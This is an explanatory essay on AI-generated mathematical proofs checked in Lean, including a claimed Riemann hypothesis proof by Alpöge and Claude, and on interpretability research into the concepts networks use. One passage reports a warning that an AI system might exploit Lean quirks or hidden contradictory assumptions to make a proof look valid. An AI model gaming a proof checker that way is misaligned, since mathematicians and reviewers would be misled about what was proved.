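Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem raised the same difficulty in 1976. They supposed that some maps needed five colours, considered one with the fewest countries, and showed that it must contain at least one of almost 2,000 arrangements of neighbouring countries. For each arrangement, their program confirmed that one could shrink the map, colour the smaller map with four colours and adapt that colouring to the original. The original map would then need only four colours, so no such map exists.

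In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas cut the number of arrangements to 633, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier announced a version that a proof assistant had fully checked. Their work made the theorem more certain but didn't give a short reason why four colours are enough.

The mathematician William Thurston, in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), thought the controversy over the original proof reflected people's desire to understand it as well as know that the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts that it was correct. He saw the purpose of mathematics as advancing human understanding, and proving theorems as only part of that work.

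### What a proof assistant checks

In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or an AI system writes a statement and its proof in a formal language. The kernel, a small part of the program, checks that each step follows from the axioms or from theorems already proved. The Mathlib library supplies definitions and theorems to build on. As noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out, the check is the same whether a mathematician, a student or a language model wrote the proof, so readers don't have to trust the author.

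Mathematicians do have to trust Lean's kernel, and Lean has had bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, because the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them.

None of these programs can check whether a formal statement matches what people had in mind. Someone who wants to prove that 8051 isn't prime might write, "There are whole numbers a and b such that a × b = 8051." Lean would accept 83 and 97 as a proof. But it would also accept 1 and 8053 as a proof of the same statement about 8053, which is prime. The author forgot to require that a and b be greater than 1. Checking the proof wouldn't reveal the omission, so a person has to read the statement.

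A file can also contain a hidden assumption. If one of its assumptions is that some number is both greater than 5 and less than 3, anything follows, including the false claim that 8053 isn't prime. In a discussion among Lean users, Jason Rute (2025) warned that an AI system might exploit such quirks to make a proof look believable, though he said this had been rare. He also thought that every axiom an author adds makes a proof "twice as hard to trust". Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, and a tool called Comparator checks that a file proves the theorem it is supposed to.

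About a week before the announcement of the Riemann proof, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London listed four questions to ask about a proof in Lean. They were whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it relies on a bug in the kernel (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). A proof can pass all four checks without explaining why the theorem is true.

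### A result that mathematicians examined first

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859, limits how irregularly the prime numbers can occur. One can estimate the number of primes up to x by adding up 1/ln n for every whole number n from 2 to x. For 2²⁰, the range in the earlier debate about primes, this gives about 82,137. The true count is 82,025, so the estimate is about 112 too high. If the hypothesis is true, then for any x above 2,657 the error is less than

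(√x × ln x) / 8π

which is about 565 for 2²⁰. There are 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion, and the estimate for them would be wrong by at most about 1.1 million.

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which Riemann applied to complex numbers (numbers with a real and an imaginary part). The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. Riemann's hypothesis is that these other points all have a real part of exactly 1/2. A zero with a larger real part would allow larger errors in the count of primes.

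Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) reports that an employee asked an unreleased version of the company's model Claude to try to prove the hypothesis. Claude failed, but it improved a longstanding result on the share of zeros that must satisfy it. It also wrote up the work as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist validate it.

Before Anthropic announced the result, two of its mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, examined the work to understand the new results and how they related to earlier ones, while another employee, Eric Easley, worked with Claude on a Lean version that passed Comparator's check. Understanding the work was relatively manageable because Claude had extended mathematicians' existing ideas.

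### Navier–Stokes

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for the solution of each of seven Millennium Prize problems. These include the Riemann hypothesis and the question of whether a flow that starts out smooth can ever break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September 2026. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours and produced around 130 billion tokens (units of text). The published manuscript is 166 pages long. At 700 tokens a page, that is about a millionth of what the agents wrote, so it can't record much of how they found the proof.

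Two weeks later, mathematicians had learned little from it. James Maynard of the University of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said that "the paper is not written for humans". He complained that it doesn't distinguish important steps from routine ones or explain how its ideas might apply elsewhere. Readers need that information to use and extend a result.

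These complaints are mainly about the writing. Mathematicians often read papers of 166 pages, and Gómez-Serrano thought this one could advance the field after "some serious re-writing". Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on the same problem with Alpöge, said that OpenAI's announcement forced him to publish his own preliminary results, which also relied heavily on AI. He admitted they weren't well written either, but said "at least the introduction has all the key ideas". The difficulty of OpenAI's paper is therefore only weak evidence that people can't understand the mathematics.

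Few mathematicians thought the result was wrong, because OpenAI had also published a proof in Lean and the code compiled. But in October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code does not correspond to the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen still thinks the code contains a solution to the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

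If so, the check supports the theorem but not the paper's written argument. Someone who spends weeks on the 166 pages may be studying an argument that no program has checked and that contains a mistake. To give readers both certainty and understanding, someone has to confirm that each part of the written explanation matches the code that proves it.

OpenAI handled a later result differently. In October it said its model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, another Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the mathematical basis of particle physics. It did not publish the 1,147-page proof. A committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with the proof, and first wants to be convinced that it is correct. Withholding the proof keeps other mathematicians from wasting time on it if it is wrong, but also prevents them from checking it. Many of the mathematicians who met at the Royal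 Society in London that month criticised such secrecy.

### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November Alpöge, who had examined Claude's August result, posted a four-page note announcing that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. According to the summary of the note in HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), work began in earnest on 6 October, the decisive combination of methods came on 15 November, and a more general version of the hypothesis followed a day later. Alpöge released 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files rather than a conventional paper. A person reading one line every ten seconds, day and night, would need five and a half years to finish them.

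The note did little to help experts understand the proof. One of them told Konstantin Kakaes, who writes Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization".

With it, they could check the result in a day. To learn what the 17 million lines prove, a reader needs only one short statement and the definitions behind it. The statement was already in Mathlib, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it more than a year earlier. In ordinary notation, the statement is that for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the library assigns one, and the condition s ≠ 1 excludes that point.

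The definitions could be wrong too, but Loeffler and Stoll used them to prove a classical theorem about primes. Their proof would probably have failed if the definitions had contained a serious mistake. Alpöge and Claude could not have chosen an easier version to prove, because the statement and its definitions existed before their proof.

On 21 November the organisations that develop Lean and Mathlib declared "full confidence" in the proof. Their joint statement, which Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes at length, certifies both the formal statement and the proof. The organisations ran several independent checkers, including two that programmers have formally proved can't accept an incorrect proof. They also ran the checkers on a plain export of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not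 interfere.

Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published his own checks, in which he compiled all the files and confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. One checker accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes and another in just over three. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that some further checks were still running on 22 November, but that the completed ones had found no errors. The proof also covers a generalised form of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function, but not for wider classes of functions.

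The result could be wrong only if several independent programs and many people had made compatible mistakes. That makes it better verified than most published theorems, which rest on the judgement of a few referees. The Clay Institute will still wait for publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians before it considers awarding the prize.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

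Alpöge wrote in his note that a written version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, but three days later he said the figure was a joke. According to Business Standard, he also admitted that the Lean code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles", and guessed that much of it would turn out to be unnecessary. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the real length at 60,000 pages but gives no source.

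Volunteers had already started a project called rh-trim to map and shrink the code. The Chinese technology site ITHome describes what they found. Only one file contained comments. The final argument took up 6.6% of the proof, and the rest built the tools for it, including established theories that Mathlib lacked. The volunteers used a program to delete everything the main theorems didn't depend on, but this removed only about 8% of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled.

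On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, released two much shorter versions that he and his colleagues had made with Claude. One has about 76,000 lines of code, 99.6% fewer than the original. The other has about 300,000 lines, with a clearer structure, extensive documentation and a guide for readers. Both prove the same five main theorems as the original and passed independent checks. Compiling the original took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine, but an ordinary computer can build the new version in an hour or two.

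Deleting lines had failed because most of the original proof was part of the argument, though the argument was needlessly long. Sernau told other users that he replaced defined terms with their full definitions until he had one long, flat proof, looked for steps to simplify, and then reorganized the result into definitions. This let him combine steps that had been in separate files. Some parts needed completely different arguments, including one connected with Vandiver's conjecture, an old problem in number theory.

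The length of the first proof was therefore a poor guide to how long an explanation needs to be. Gödel's speed-up theorem shows that some true statements have no readable proof from a given set of axioms, but an enormous first proof is little evidence that a theorem is one of them. Even shorter versions may be possible. One commenter claimed to have finished about 70% of another version in 35,000 lines, using an OpenAI model on a $100 subscription, which would suggest a total of about 50,000 lines.

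A shorter proof is not necessarily easier to read. The version that Sernau's team wrote for readers is about four times as long as the compact one, because readers need headings, comments and intermediate results that a proof-checking program doesn't. The extra length does little harm, since people can study the long version while programs check both.

Several people have also tried to turn the code into ordinary mathematics. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo produced a draft within days with help from three AI systems. The Czech site Root.cz reports two longer attempts, one by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki and one from the rh-lean-roadmap project.

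| Version | Length | Who wrote it | State in late November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Lean code, 20 November | 17.4 million lines | Alpöge and Claude | Passed several independent checkers |
| Rubinstein's draft, 22 November | 265 pages | Rubinstein, with Claude, Codex and Gemini | Incomplete |
| Compact Lean code, 25 November | About 76,000 lines | Claude, directed by Sernau and colleagues | Passed several independent checkers |
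| Lean code for readers, 25 November | About 300,000 lines | Claude, directed by Sernau and colleagues | Passed several independent checkers |
| rh-lean-roadmap | 1,687 pages | The project, with substantial AI help | No full human review |
| Naskręcki's version | 1,155 pages | Naskręcki, with substantial AI help | No full human review |

ITHome estimates that the compact code corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of readable mathematics. The estimate has no basis, because it assumes that the original corresponded to 250,000 pages, although the result looks consistent with Naskręcki's version. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London made a more careful guess in WIRED Japan's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している* that mathematicians working together could produce a readable version of under 10,000 pages, and perhaps under 1,000.

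The blog Computational Complexity (2026) defines the de Bruijn factor as the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one. At 40 lines a page, Naskręcki's version has about 46,000 lines, so the factor would be about 1.6 for the compact code and about 376 for the original code. The low figure suggests that the formal proof has little padding left. Even so, 1,155 pages of unfamiliar mathematics is a lot to learn, and reviewers haven't confirmed that these pages match the code, which would be the obvious thing to check after Hansen's finding about the Navier–Stokes paper.

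### The idea of the proof

Alpöge's note traces the proof to a method that Sergei Stepanov developed for a version of the Riemann hypothesis that mathematicians had already proved. In that version, the task is to limit the number N of solutions to an equation in a finite number system. Stepanov constructed a polynomial of degree D that has a root at every solution and repeats each of those roots at least m times. A non-zero polynomial of degree D has at most D roots, counting repeats, so

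m × N ≤ D.

If the degree is 1,000 and every solution is a root ten times over, there are at most 100 solutions.

One can detect repeated roots by taking derivatives. For example, (x − 3)² and its derivative, 2(x − 3), are both zero at x = 3. Whole numbers don't have derivatives, so there was no obvious way to use this trick on the ordinary primes. Alpöge writes that he and Claude imitated the repeated roots with theta lifts, established operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. To study the primes up to X, Claude proposed a chain of √X theta lifts. For primes up to 2²⁰, that would be 1,024 lifts.

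Rubinstein has set out the core of the argument in 15 steps, which Root.cz summarises. The proof constructs mathematical objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large, and gets its estimates from the conflict between these properties. A simpler example uses whole numbers. The smallest positive whole number divisible by 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, so any whole number from 0 to a million that is divisible by 2²⁰ must be zero. In the proof itself, the objects come from elliptic curves and theta functions, and the conflict leads to the exponent 1/2 in the Riemann hypothesis.

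This outline gives the strategy but doesn't explain why it works. A reader can't tell why √X theta lifts is the right length for the chain, or what would go wrong with a shorter one. Rubinstein's longer draft also leaves several intermediate results without a proof that people can easily follow.

The outline suggests that the difficulty for mathematicians lies more in the argument's length and the knowledge it requires than in missing concepts of the kind McGinn had in mind. Theta lifts, elliptic curves and Stepanov's method all have an existing literature. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Few people know all of it, and Alpöge acknowledges that some of the methods lie outside his own field. But specialists could each learn a part and teach it to the others.

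The proof may still contain a new concept. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford compares the proof with OpenAI's October proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Researchers who analysed the October proof found many familiar ideas, which people "had toyed with" but never combined. Keating's first impression of the new proof was that it was completely different. If the chain of theta lifts becomes a standard technique with its own name, people will have learned a new concept from a machine, roughly as the chess grandmasters tried to.

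### Releasing a proof before understanding it

In a news report that the blog Off the Kuff reproduces, Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof without fully understanding it. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal thought Alpöge should have prepared an intelligible account before announcing the result, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

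Alpöge doesn't claim to fully understand the argument. He wrote that he was presenting it before mastering "a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He said he released only code because he didn't want a poor AI-written paper attached to this problem and couldn't write anything readable himself. The Navier–Stokes case gives some support to his concern about a poor paper, since a paper that doesn't match the checked proof may mislead people who try to learn from it.

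It is a weaker reason for announcing the result so soon. Sernau's team published a shorter version and one written for readers within five days of the release, so Anthropic could probably have included both by waiting a little longer. In August, the company had its mathematicians examine a much smaller result before announcing it. Alpöge mentioned a constraint on the timing that he had discussed with Anthropic's leadership, and the company's stock market debut was about to be major news. Waiting would also have delayed outsiders from checking and explaining the proof.

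Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, noted that mathematicians can at least consult a human author, whereas OpenAI publishes its results without naming one. How much it helps to consult Alpöge depends on what he understands. David Holmes of Leiden University told Quanta Magazine that authorship traditionally includes having the idea, taking responsibility for mistakes and being able to answer questions about the work. He doesn't think a language model can fill all these roles. Hexagon, a new server for mathematics papers, now requires contributors to disclose how much of a submission AI wrote and how much of it they understand.

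An unfinished 940-page human proof appeared on the same day as Alpöge's announcement. Its author, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for almost twelve years without AI. Conrad, who had supervised his doctorate, called the draft credible and without major gaps, but readers using AI models reported problems within hours, and Masullo said it wasn't fit for submission. Mathematicians can't yet be sure that his proof works, but they can ask him what he meant and whether he can repair a step. Nobody can answer every question about the proof by Alpöge and Claude, although mathematicians are almost certain that it works.

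When Sernau's team released the shorter versions, they warned that no mathematician had read the whole proof and that there was no accompanying paper. A day later, Rubinstein finished checking the compact code with software, which is different from reading it. His 15 steps are the best evidence so far that someone outside Anthropic understands the central argument, but they don't show that anyone could reconstruct the rest.

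On 29 November Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, announced that it had extended the method to the zeta functions of certain larger number systems. An independent check the next day confirmed that the code compiled and that it assumed three outside theorems as axioms. Someone still has to confirm that these axioms match the published theorems. Even if they do, the extension may not show that people understand the method, although extending a result would normally be stronger evidence of that. An AI system can extend another system's proof without anyone being able to say which idea made the extension possible, so researchers would have to ask what the people involved could do without their programs.

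Maynard thinks the proof will eventually bring great understanding. He also pointed out that almost nobody had doubted the hypothesis, and said, "We really wanted to know why it was true." Anyone who had assumed it in their work can now drop the assumption, which confirms their results but doesn't explain them.

Thurston's career suggests that a field can suffer when results arrive faster than explanations. As a young man he proved major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and wrote them up in a style outsiders found hard to follow. Within a few years many mathematicians had left the subject, and some advised students not to enter it because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He didn't think the subject was exhausted. When he moved on to the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, he spent much more time explaining his way of thinking to others, and many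 of them later proved theorems of their own.

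## What interpretability finds about the concepts capable systems use

Mathematicians can study the proof of the Riemann hypothesis because Alpöge and Claude wrote it out, however clumsily. But much of what a neural network has learned never appears in its output, and people can find it only by examining the network's internal activity, as interpretability research does. This research can help show whether a system's internal concepts, which are patterns of activity that stand for features of the input or task, stay close to human ones as the system passes human level.

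### Olah's curve and the case for convergence

For decades most people assumed that nobody could work out what happens inside a neural network. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, credits Chris Olah as one of the first to try systematically. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger describes Olah's graph of how interpretable models are as they get stronger.

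The curve starts high because a very simple model, such as one that predicts house prices by adding up a few weighted facts, has few numbers to read. It falls for small neural networks, which Olah thinks use confused versions of the concepts they need because they lack the capacity for the real ones. It then rises as networks improve. Olah found the concepts in the image classifier InceptionV1 clearer than those in AlexNet, an older and weaker one. He expected the curve to keep rising until networks reached about human level, then fall as they used concepts that were still crisp but increasingly alien.

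People may still be able to learn concepts that are alien to them. In the comments on Hubinger's post, Olah guessed that AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned only by playing against itself, had concepts that human players lack. He hoped that people could understand them with effort, and expected the effort to grow as systems got stronger.

Other researchers expect capable systems to keep concepts that people share. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis starts from the fact that most details of the world matter only locally. A box of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, summarize almost everything about them that affects the rest of the room. Any mind that has to predict what the gas will do benefits from those concepts. Wentworth expects the same of most everyday concepts, such as trees.

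In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. They tested this on about a thousand pictures with captions. For each picture, they listed the ten most similar pictures according to an image model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, then counted how many of the listed pictures had their captions on the other list. Better language models agreed more with the image models, but the highest overlap was only about 16%, compared with about 1% expected by chance. The researchers leave open whether 16% means strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement.

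If Olah is right, researchers will recognise a shrinking share of the concepts in superhuman systems, whereas Wentworth's view implies that they will still recognise most of them. The Platonic hypothesis could be true along with Olah's curve, because it predicts only that two such systems will resemble each other. That resemblance would not help people much if both systems used the same alien concepts.

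Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that larger models won't by themselves close the gap between human and machine concepts. The gap seemed to narrow while machines were approaching human performance, but they expect it will probably widen as machines become able to do what people can't. Better performance alone doesn't imply new concepts, however. A pocket calculator multiplies better than anyone without using a new concept.

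A direct test did not support the rising part of Olah's curve. In 2023 Roland Zimmermann and colleagues showed people images that strongly activated one unit of a classifier, then asked which of two new images would also activate it. They tested nine classifiers, and people found none of the newer ones easier than InceptionV1 and some harder. The test looked at single units, so it would miss any clear concepts spread over many units.

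### Reading chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a good system to search for concepts shared with humans, because it trained without human games and so couldn't have copied them from people. McGrath and colleagues searched its network with probes. A probe is a simple formula used to predict the value of a known concept, such as how freely the pieces can move, from the activity in one layer.

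The researchers took positions from 100,000 human games, calculated the concept's value in each, and recorded the layer's activity. They then chose weights, most of them zero, that brought a weighted sum of the activity as close as possible to the concept's value. Finally, they tried the formula on 30,000 new positions and scored it by

r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average).

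Suppose four positions have values of 0, 2, 4 and 6, and the probe predicts 1, 2, 3 and 6. The squared errors add up to 2, and the squared distances from the average of 3 add up to 20, so r² is 1 − 2/20, or 0.9. A probe that always predicted the average would score 0.

Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a chess program with handwritten rules for judging positions. The probes could detect many of these concepts, including some complex ones. They predicted Stockfish's overall score of a position with an r² above 0.75 by the tenth of the network's 20 layers. They could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, so the network looks at least one move ahead even without AlphaZero's search.

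McGrath and colleagues repeated the test on versions of the network saved during a million training steps.

| Training steps | What appeared |
|---|---|
| 10,000–30,000 | The value of having more or stronger pieces |
| About 32,000 | Many other concepts became easier to read, and king safety and mobility began to help predict the network's evaluations |
| 25,000–60,000 | Standard openings |
| About 128,000 | Piece values close to those in chess books |

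A second training run produced much the same concepts at much the same times, though runs differed in some of their preferred moves. In one opening, two of four runs strongly preferred to answer with a knight move and the other two with a pawn move. The two moves are about equally good according to chess theory. Someone who believes in natural abstractions would expect runs to agree on what matters in chess and vary where the game allows a choice.

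An r² of 0.75 still leaves a quarter of the variation unexplained, and probes did poorly on several concepts involving pawns. For some other concepts, probes worked in early layers but did worse in later ones. This happened with material imbalance, which concerns the value of different combinations of pieces, once training had passed about 100,000 steps. AlphaZero may have moved away from the human concept as it grew stronger, as Olah's curve would suggest. It may also have finished using the information by those layers, or stored it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

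The researchers looked at the positions where the probe's prediction was furthest from Stockfish's score. In all 12 where the probe was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring rules don't need to allow for such a capture, because its search continues until an exchange of pieces is over. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the capture.

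McGrath and colleagues also summarised each layer with 36 recurring patterns that they had not chosen beforehand. One pattern in the third layer showed how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. Most of the patterns in the later layers remain unexplained.

A probe shows that information is present in the network but doesn't show that the network uses it. AlphaZero's network also needs search to play at a superhuman level, and this study didn't examine the search. Finding readable concepts in the network therefore doesn't establish that people could understand everything that makes AlphaZero superhuman.

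In a review below Hubinger's post, Daniel Filan noted that players had learned a lot from Go programs' moves, but as far as he knew nobody had learned anything new about Go from the programs' internal activity. Researchers later did learn new things from models' internal activity in chess, with the concepts they taught to grandmasters, and in medicine, with the Alzheimer's biomarker.

### Splitting a network's activity into features

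Probes can find only the concepts someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a smaller network that learns, without a list of concepts, to break the activity of the network being studied into separate patterns called features.

A sparse autoencoder is needed because a network seems to store more concepts than it has units, so each unit helps represent many of them. Suppose a layer has two units and uses three concepts. Concept A activates only the first unit, B activates only the second, and C activates both, with strengths of 0.6 and 0.8. If the units' activations are 3 and 4, the cause could be A at strength 3 and B at strength 4, or C alone at strength 5. A sparse autoencoder is designed to choose the second explanation, which has a total strength of 5 rather than 7, on the assumption that only a few concepts are relevant at any moment.

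A real one has far more features than the layer has units. It describes the activity x as

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where each d is a fixed pattern of activity and each f is how strongly that pattern is present. Training adjusts the patterns to make the squared error plus a penalty on the total of the f's as small as possible. Researchers, or a language model working for them, then read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label. They can test the label by strengthening the feature and watching what the model does. When Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in 2024, Claude brought the bridge into almost every answer.

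In that work, Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 were active at a time, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the layer's activity. The variation that features don't capture can matter a great deal. When OpenAI extracted 16 million features from GPT-4 the same year and replaced the original activity with a version rebuilt from them, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

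These percentages also overstate how much people understand, because they include every feature that helps reconstruct the activity, even if nobody knows what the feature represents.

### Tracing how a model reaches one answer

Features show which concepts are active, but not how those concepts lead to an answer. Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, connect features in several steps.

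1. Researchers train a replacement for part of each layer, which computes nearly the same output from features that are easier to label.
2. They run one prompt through the model and record the active features. Whatever the replacement gets wrong goes into separate error terms.
3. They hold fixed the parts of the model that move information between words. Each feature's effect on later features then becomes a simple multiplication, and the effects add up.
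4. They draw the features as points and the effects as arrows from the prompt to the answer, and remove the weak ones.
5. They group similar features, label them, and change some in the original model to see whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

In one prompt, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model output "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than a probe can give, because it shows that the model used the concept of Texas to reach its answer.

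*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that its graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even those show only part of the computation. A graph for a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person hours to understand.

The model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was not superhuman at tasks like naming capitals, so the failures on the other three-quarters of prompts are weak evidence of alien concepts and probably come mostly from the method. The Haiku result is also no guide to the much stronger systems of 2026. To test Olah's curve, researchers would have to apply one method to a series of increasingly strong models and see whether the share of satisfying graphs eventually falls.

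Those systems also work for much longer. An attribution graph usually explains the choice of a single token, while OpenAI's agents produced many billions of tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and Joshi, 2026) argues that methods designed for static models are limited when a system makes a long series of decisions that build on one another. Someone could understand every graph they looked at and still not know why the agents chose one approach over another.

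### Whether the effort is misguided

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that years of work on the inner mechanisms of neural networks have produced little of practical use. They compare AI models to other complex systems, such as the weather, that people can't understand by tracking each small part. They doubt anyone could compress a terabyte-sized model into an explanation a person could grasp. They would rather study broad patterns of activity, such as those associated with honesty, and use them to monitor and control a model.

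Two findings from DeepMind support their view. Google DeepMind reduced its work on sparse autoencoders in 2025 after finding that simple probes were better at detecting harmful requests. An earlier DeepMind team worked out part of how the company's Chinchilla model picks the right letter in multiple-choice questions, but the explanation worked less well when the team changed the letters.

The objection is strongest against Olah's most ambitious goal of translating a whole network into code that people can read, even if the code is as long as an operating system. In the discussion under Hubinger's post, Olah's colleague Gabriel Goh said that such a translation should be able to replace the network without losing accuracy. The features from GPT-4 fall far short of that standard. Hewitt and colleagues doubt that even a complete map would be enough. Biologists have mapped every connection in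 the nervous system of a tiny worm and still don't understand how it works.

The objection has less force against explanations of particular behaviours, which don't require anyone to compress the whole model. Some of these explanations are thorough even though the method they describe is strange. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small network that had learned to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours. It had turned each number into angles and combined them with rules such as

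cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

Nobody teaches clock arithmetic this way, but anyone who knows trigonometry can follow it. An expert had to work hard to find it, which fits Olah's idea that strange concepts take more effort but are still within reach. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues later found that networks of a slightly different design can learn another method for the same task, so even in arithmetic, networks won't necessarily converge on the same method.

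Hubinger thinks the fall at the end of Olah's curve might disappear if the person examining the network had AI assistance. But the assistant would still have to explain the network to someone. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) describes tools that produce statistical models for AI agents to interpret, and tests them by having language models interpret the results. It acknowledges that this may not measure how well people can interpret them.

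### Why familiar concepts are easier to find

Nearly all of these methods favour concepts that people already have. Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of concepts, as probes do, but someone still has to recognise what the examples that activate a feature most strongly have in common before labelling it. This takes seconds if the examples are all about bridges, but if they share a property that nobody has a word for, they look like a random collection, and the feature stays unlabelled or gets the name of the nearest familiar idea.

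If familiar concepts are easier to label than alien ones, the share of a network's features left unlabelled is a better sign of alien concepts than the labels are. Suppose a network uses 500 familiar concepts and 500 alien ones, and researchers label 80% of the familiar ones and 10% of the alien ones. Then 89% of the labels will be for familiar concepts, although these are only half of the network's concepts. If a stronger network uses 200 familiar concepts and 800 alien ones, and researchers label them at the same rates, two-thirds of the labels will still be for familiar concepts, but the unlabelled share will rise from 55% to 76%. A large unlabelled share can also have other causes, because bad tools leave features unlabelled and some features may mean nothing.

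People are also quick to see meaning where there is none. One popular method highlights the parts of an image that mattered most to a network's decision. McGrath and colleagues mention a study in which the pictures this method produced looked the same for trained and untrained networks. An untrained network has learned nothing, so such pictures can't show what a trained one has learned. Researchers can guard against this mistake by also running each method on an untrained network. McGrath and colleagues guarded against a similar error by training probes to predict random numbers.

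The evidence so far shows that capable networks, notably AlphaZero, use many human concepts, but it can't show that they use few non-human ones.

### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim think researchers should invent words for machine concepts instead of forcing them into existing vocabulary. In 2017 OpenAI found a unit that tracked whether a product review was positive or negative, and called it a sentiment neuron. The label makes it easy to assume that the unit matches the human idea of sentiment. A new word would remind researchers that they still have to find out where the two differ. It would also be shorter than a paragraph of description, and people could combine it with other words.

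A language model turns each word it reads into a list of numbers. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) gave a small model, Gemma-3-4B, a new word with its own list. To each of hundreds of questions, they added a request that used the new word to describe the kind of answer wanted. They paired each question with an answer that had a certain quality, such as being a single sentence. Training adjusted only the new word's numbers until the model tended to produce such answers.

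They did this for seven qualities, including flattery, wrongness and length. On average, using the new word closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training examples. The researchers then asked the model what each word meant and had another model summarise its replies. Using the summary in place of the word closed 83% of the gap.

When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of its word for single-sentence answers, one of its suggestions was "lack". This makes no sense to a person, but asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer of Gemini, a larger model, from 37 sentences to 4. They call such words machine-only synonyms. "Lack" is a small example of models sharing an association that people don't have, although both models come from Google and may have learned it from similar data.

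A summary can also produce the right effect without having the right meaning. The summary for the wrong-answer word closed 127% of the gap, so the answers it produced scored as even more wrong than the examples. But its instructions were to give random words, broken sentences and misspellings. Someone who relied on it would have concluded that the word meant nonsense rather than a wrong answer.

Most of these experiments gave a machine a word for something people already understood. Two came closer to giving people a word for something a machine understood. In the first, researchers trained a word on answers that a Gemma model had rated highly. Answers averaged 3.8 out of 5 when the prompt asked for "extremely" good answers in this sense, and 3.2 when it asked for the reverse. In the second, a word stood for answers to which Gemini assigned a higher probability than a reference answer. Gemma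 produced such answers 67% of the time with the word and 28% of the time when it saw examples instead.

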